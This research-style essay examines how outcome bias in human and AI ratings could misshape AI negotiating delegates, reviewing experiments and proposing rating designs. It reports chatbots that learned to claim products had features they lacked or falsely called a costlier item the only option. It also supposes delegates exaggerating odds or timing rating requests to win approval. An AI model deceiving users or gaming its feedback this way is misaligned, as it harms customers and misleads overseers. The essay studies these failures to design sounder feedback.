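If luck averages out, copies that learned from seven-point ratings should behave much the same whether or not the raters knew the price. Copies that learned from thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings should do worse when the raters knew it. Those copies should hold out too often in the first situation if most people hope for more than £80 there, and accept too often in the second if most people are content with £80. Repeating the training with only a few ratings per situation would show how much the number of deals matters.

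Simulated raters would make this cheaper, since a researcher could give them any λ and any target, but the experiment would then mostly check the arithmetic. The main uncertainty is how sharply people's approval rises when a result passes the price they had in mind. The researchers could learn a good deal about that before training anything, by collecting the ratings and averaging them for each choice. They would still need to train the delegates to find out whether the delegates do something nobody planned for, such as inventing a low offer to make the price look good.

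## Which ways of collecting ratings reduce the bias?

The only sure way to keep luck out of a rating is to collect it before the user knows the result, but she then has to rely on what the agent tells her. Suppose the delegate selling her bicycle turns down £80 and tells her there is a 90% chance the buyer will come back with £100, when the true chance is 60%. If she rates the delegate at once, she may reward the exaggeration. Waiting for the buyer's answer gives her some chance of noticing it, but her rating will then also depend on what the buyer happened to decide.

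### The case for waiting

Liang and colleagues argue for showing raters what followed from the advice before asking them to rate it. Someone who rates advice before acting on it is rating her own expectations, which a chatbot can raise by exaggerating. Because real consequences can be slow or harmful, they use a language model to simulate them. The simulator doesn't need to see what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot gains nothing by making a product sound better than it is.

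The test used simulated shops. A customer had one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and picked from three products. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model simulated the customer and chose which of two shops had served it better.

Liang and colleagues also measured how well the customer really did, which they call true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. For example, a customer who paid $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 scored 0.77.

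A small chatbot trained on immediate ratings got nearly perfect satisfaction scores, but its customers' true utility averaged −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the same chatbot was trained on ratings that took account of simulated results, true utility rose to 0.18. It was still 0.12 when a small model simulated the results less accurately.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots. Participants rated the service after choosing. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

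| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choice to keep or return the product | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings, although one was much worse for its customers. This is good evidence against relying on immediate ratings when users can't check what they are told.

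However, the study hardly tests the effect of luck on ratings. The outcomes depended mostly on fixed facts about the products, which the chatbot could look up. A customer who finds that her television lacks 8K resolution has learned that the advice was bad, so she is right to lower her rating. Some product descriptions left a feature unspecified, which added a little uncertainty, but the study didn't separate good advice that turned out badly from bad advice.

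Delaying the ratings also didn't expose every problem. In one simulated conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on later ratings recommended one at $950 and said it was the only suitable option, although another suitable model cost $770. Raters learned only about the product they had bought, so they couldn't tell that the claim was false. Showing them the alternatives would solve that problem, but learning the forgone outcome also leads principals to punish agents for good decisions. A developer could perhaps reveal fixed facts about the alternatives, such as the other dishwasher's price, without revealing how any gambles would have turned out.

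### Hiding the result

Brownback and Kuhn studied the opposite situation, in which luck played a large part and the agent had nothing to lie about. They had 266 students at two American universities play 13 rounds with changing partners. The principal won $6 if a die showed one of her winning numbers. She started with one number, and her agent could buy her up to four more at 50 cents each. She saw how many he had bought and could then cut his pay by up to $4, which cost her 25 cents for each dollar she cut.

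Principals who saw the die first cut 67 cents less after a win than after a loss, and 36 cents less for each number the agent bought. A win therefore reduced the cut by as much as buying nearly two more numbers. Principals who saw the die only afterwards cut 57 cents less per number, so hiding the roll at first seems to have made them respond more to effort. Brownback and Kuhn write in their introduction that the response doubled, but they estimate an increase of 58%, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08).

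The effect of punishment depends on whether it goes to the right agents. Agents who had bought fewer than four numbers bought about 0.12 more in the next round for each dollar of pay they lost. Those who had bought all four but still lost pay bought about 0.2 fewer per dollar.

Brownback and Kuhn let some principals choose whether to see the die before deciding on the cut. About 90% looked when it was free, and 30% looked even when it cost them 25 cents. Having the choice didn't make them more careful, since each number the agent bought now reduced the cut by only 7 cents. An app that only offered to hide the result until the user had given her rating would therefore probably do little to reduce the bias.

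Agents understood the bias better. When they controlled whether the principal saw the die, they revealed 85% of wins and 46% of losses. Sixty-four percent were willing to pay 25 cents to show a win, and showing one reduced the cut by about 44 cents. By analogy, a delegate that chose when to ask for a rating might learn to ask just after a good sale. The developer can prevent this by fixing the timing in advance.

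Brownback and Kuhn also tested 99 online workers as outside judges, who had no stake in the die roll and paid a small fee to punish. They cut 28 cents less after a win, and 20 cents less for each number the agent had bought. A win therefore had the same effect as 1.4 extra numbers, compared with 1.9 for the principals. Outsiders may be slightly less biased, but replacing the principal with one doesn't remove the bias. More encouragingly, Brownback and Kuhn report in their conclusion that outsiders who could choose whether to see the die did not punish based on luck, although they looked 55% of the time.

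Asking raters what an agent is like in general doesn't remove the effect of luck. In an experiment by Brownback and Kuhn, 100 online workers saw one round and guessed how many numbers that agent had bought on average across all 13 rounds, with a $1 prize for a close guess. Their guesses were 0.16 numbers higher if the principal had won, about a third of the effect of seeing the agent buy one more number. The workers had no winnings to share and had a reason to be accurate, so Brownback and Kuhn conclude that luck changes what people believe about an agent as well as how they feel.

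If even outsiders are biased when they know the result, the developer has to withhold it from them. In a quick sale, there may be no time to ask the user for a rating before the buyer replies, but the developer could later show outsiders the record of the negotiation with the ending removed. Luck in the result would then not affect their ratings, though anything misleading the delegate had said could mislead them as easily as the user.

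### Changing what raters have to answer

Developers may still get a useful rating from a user who already knows the result by asking about the decision and the outcome separately. Separate questions reduced the effect of luck on how clients rated the imaginary financial advisor, but didn't remove it.

Separate questions may work better when the client is sure which choice was right. In *Can advisors eliminate the outcome bias in judgements and outcome-based emotions?*, Bachmann (2018) had people make investment decisions with or without an advisor, then randomly assigned them a gain, a loss or neither. Advisors who removed any doubt about the quality of the decision could eliminate the bias in how people judged it, especially after bad results. But people with an advisor reacted more emotionally to bad results than people without one, after accounting for how good they thought the decision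 was. They were also less willing to decide the same way again.

This suggests that a user could answer a question about the decision fairly and still give one star for the experience as a whole. A developer who wants to train a delegate to make good decisions should use the answer about the decision. But an agent who is convincing but wrong might protect his ratings just as well as one who is right. If the delegate explains its own decisions, this way of reducing the effect of luck makes the problem of persuasion worse.

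Users could also commit to their criteria beforehand. Stating a preference doesn't seem to be enough, since the principals in Heidelberg had requested a level of risk and still let luck affect their ratings. Setting the bonuses in advance isn't enough either, because most of Mukherjee and Tracy's principals planned to reward good luck.

Applying the user's criteria without asking her again would probably work better. Suppose she says before the sale that she won't risk getting less than £70 for the bicycle. Software could then mark the decision to hold out as a mistake whatever the buyer does next, because it carries a 40% chance of getting £40. This method only covers preferences that she can put into words and remembers to mention.

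Raters might also correct themselves if they saw a summary of what their ratings encourage, as principals do in Loewenfeld's follow-up experiment. This would be harder in an app, because users rate only what happened, whereas Loewenfeld's principals set a bonus for every possible result, so the summary can show them exactly what they reward. An app could tell someone selling bicycles that she gives an average of 4.8 stars when buyers come back and 2.1 when they don't, but few people sell enough bicycles to produce useful averages.

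Raters may also find a decision easier to judge if they can compare it with another. Brownback and Kuhn cite a 1995 experiment by Blount in which outcomes mattered less when people could compare an agent's intentions with those of others. A developer could use this by showing a user two ways of handling the same offer and asking which she would prefer. The comparison should leave out the results, because if she sees that one delegate got £100 and the other £80, she can just pick the higher price. It also seems wise to withhold what other users got, since clients in Gillenkirch and Velthuis's study gave high payoffs even more weight when they could see everyone's results.

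### Rating all the possible results together

A simulator like Liang and colleagues' could show raters a hundred versions of the same sale, but this would help only if they judged all the versions together.

In the bicycle example, let *X* be what holding out pays minus the £80 offer, so *X* is +20 with a probability of 60% and −40 with a probability of 40%. Suppose raters see one simulated sale at a time and approve of holding out whenever it won, meaning that *X* is above zero. Over *n* simulated sales, the share of approvals will be about

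P(X > 0) = 0.6, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / n)

The standard error is 0.049 after 100 simulated sales and 0.0049 after 10,000. More simulations make the estimate more precise, but it still measures only how often holding out wins, so training would still favour holding out.

Now suppose a rater sees the whole spread before giving a single rating. Holding out brings £100 in 60 sales and £40 in the other 40, while accepting brings £80 in all 100. The average of *X* is

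0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 40 = −4

so holding out is worse by £4 on average. If the rater takes the average over the whole spread, the realised gap and the expected gap in Loewenfeld's formula are the same, and

opinion = λ × (−4) + (1 − λ) × (−4) = −4

The outcome weight λ drops out, so even a rater who cares only about results would rate holding out correctly. A rater who dislikes risk can also lower her rating of holding out further because of the 40 bad sales, which she couldn't do by approving or disapproving of one sale at a time.

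The problem of separate judgments also affects the theory behind later ratings. Liang and colleagues prove that ratings come close to ideal feedback when raters give them after enough of the consequences are known. But the proof assumes that raters compare the results they actually got, and that they prefer the better result more reliably when the difference is larger. Such raters show outcome bias when luck decides the result. In the bicycle example, their formula implies that training favours holding out if raters prefer a result that is £20 better at least 79% of the time. If they prefer it less often, the £40 losses carry enough weight that training favours accepting.

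Rating the whole spread of outcomes would reduce the bias only if people considered all the outcomes together. Someone who sees that holding out won in 60 cases out of 100 might just count the wins, so the display should show the prices and leave out the number of wins. The odds must also come from a source other than the delegate, because the delegate could exaggerate them. No one seems to have run an experiment on this kind of rating yet, though it would be cheap to do.

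### Using an AI judge

Developers increasingly use AI judges, which are language models that score other systems' work. An AI judge has one clear advantage over a user, because the developer can delete the result from the record before the judge reads it, whereas the user will find out what she was paid.

Nobody seems to have tested whether AI judges rate an agent's decision differently when only luck changes. The nearest evidence suggests that they would also be biased if they saw the outcome. Nakayashiki cites a 2024 study by Almeida and colleagues that repeated an experiment on hindsight and legal responsibility and found much larger effects in language models than in people. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among the biases of AI judges: they may overlook faulty reasoning and consider only whether the final answer is right. This is a bit like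 overlooking a bad decision because it turned out well by luck, though the right answer to a question doesn't depend on chance.

An AI judge that imitates users well can also copy their biases. Liang and colleagues' simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority of real people in all ten scenarios they tried. Such agreement is reassuring when the question is factual, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. But a judge that predicted users' satisfaction equally well after a lucky gamble would reproduce their outcome bias. The developer should therefore ask the judge about the decision rather than how pleased the user would be.

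Better instructions may help. Nakayashiki also changed the instructions that models followed when they wrote lessons. Telling them to consider first whether the decision had been sound, given what was known beforehand, cut choices of the worse tool after a chance failure from 11.6% to 7.5%. The rate fell to 3.1% when models instead got one set of instructions for both successes and failures, which invited them to say if nothing needed to change.

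The benefit varied a lot between models. The reminder about decision quality cut the rate at which Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the worse tool from 12.5% to zero, but it didn't help Mistral Large 4. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after these lessons, even without either change. These models were writing and using lessons, not giving ratings, so it's only a guess that the same instructions would improve their ratings.

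If the developer hides the result from an AI judge, the judge faces the same problem as a user who rates early. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI judges on incorrect answers. Adding a plausible explanation made the judges reject these answers about 13 percentage points less often on average, though two judges rejected them more often. Deliberately persuasive explanations worked no better than plain ones, so a delegate could mislead a judge without trying to.

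*Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) gives an example closer to advice. An AI judge ranked highest the system whose recommendations led to the worst decisions, apparently because that system recommended too much, at length and with confidence. This result comes from one family of judges on one task.

Letting the judge investigate for itself doesn't fully remove the bias. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) found that a false note about an earlier reviewer's verdict could overturn up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, even when the judge had tools to check the evidence.

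Adding more judges doesn't help much if they make the same mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), going from one vote to a majority of five raised a small model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Voting was unlikely to help much anyway, because the model was wrong more often than right. But the paper attributes the small gain to the votes not being independent, which would also limit the gain from better judges if the same confident explanation misled them all.

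It would therefore be sensible to hide both the result and the delegate's commentary from the judge. The judge would see the offers, the replies, the delegate's moves and odds from a separate source, but not the delegate's account of why it had bargained well.

### Recording the process and checking the promises

A developer can also collect information that doesn't depend on anyone's satisfaction. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 216 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, and AI models then played the same games among themselves. In the medium-difficulty version, people and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got similar results, achieving 59% and 62% of the largest possible gain respectively.

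But people and GPT-4o had bargained differently. People mostly asked for about as many chips as they offered, while GPT-4o often offered more than it asked for, and the other copies of GPT-4o readily accepted. Qian and colleagues warn that such a negotiator might give away too much against a tougher opponent. They recommend recording an agent's gain along with how it bargains and whether its strategy fits the user's intentions, attitude to risk and sense of what is acceptable.

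How well the delegate's choices fit the user's attitude to risk matters most here, because nobody can judge that from the price alone. Two delegates might both sell a bicycle for £100, one by finding a keen buyer and the other by taking a risk that the user had ruled out.

Luck can also affect measures of process. Qian and colleagues counted some moves as regrettable because a better opportunity came up later in the game. This helps explain how a game went, but a player who couldn't have foreseen the opportunity may not have made a mistake. Their other measures, such as how much a player would gain from their own offer, depend only on the offer.

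Results are still useful for checking what the delegate promised. A developer could require it to state the chance that the buyer will come back before it turns down an offer, and then compare these forecasts with what happened. A standard penalty for a forecast *q* is (1 − *q*)² if the buyer comes back and *q*² if he doesn't. If the true chance is *p*, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

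The delegate's forecast affects only the last term, which is zero when the forecast equals the true probability. If the delegate says 90% when the true probability is 60%, its average penalty rises by 0.09.

The honest forecast gets a lower penalty on average, but a buyer can't see this from a single sale. The exaggerated forecast gets a smaller penalty than the honest one (0.01 against 0.16) when the buyer comes back, which happens 60% of the time, and a much larger one (0.81 against 0.36) when he doesn't. A developer with thousands of sales would easily see the difference, and could train the delegate on the average penalty so that luck in single sales doesn't mislead it.

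The user could then rate the decision before the result, using forecasts that the delegate has a reason to keep honest. Afterwards she would answer only factual questions, such as whether the money arrived and whether the delegate described the offer correctly. None of these studies tested this combination.

It would also let the delegate exaggerate the danger of holding out without any penalty, because if it accepts £80, nobody learns whether the buyer would have paid £100. The developer could check by having the delegate hold out in a few randomly chosen sales, but some users would then get £40 for a bicycle that could have sold for £80.
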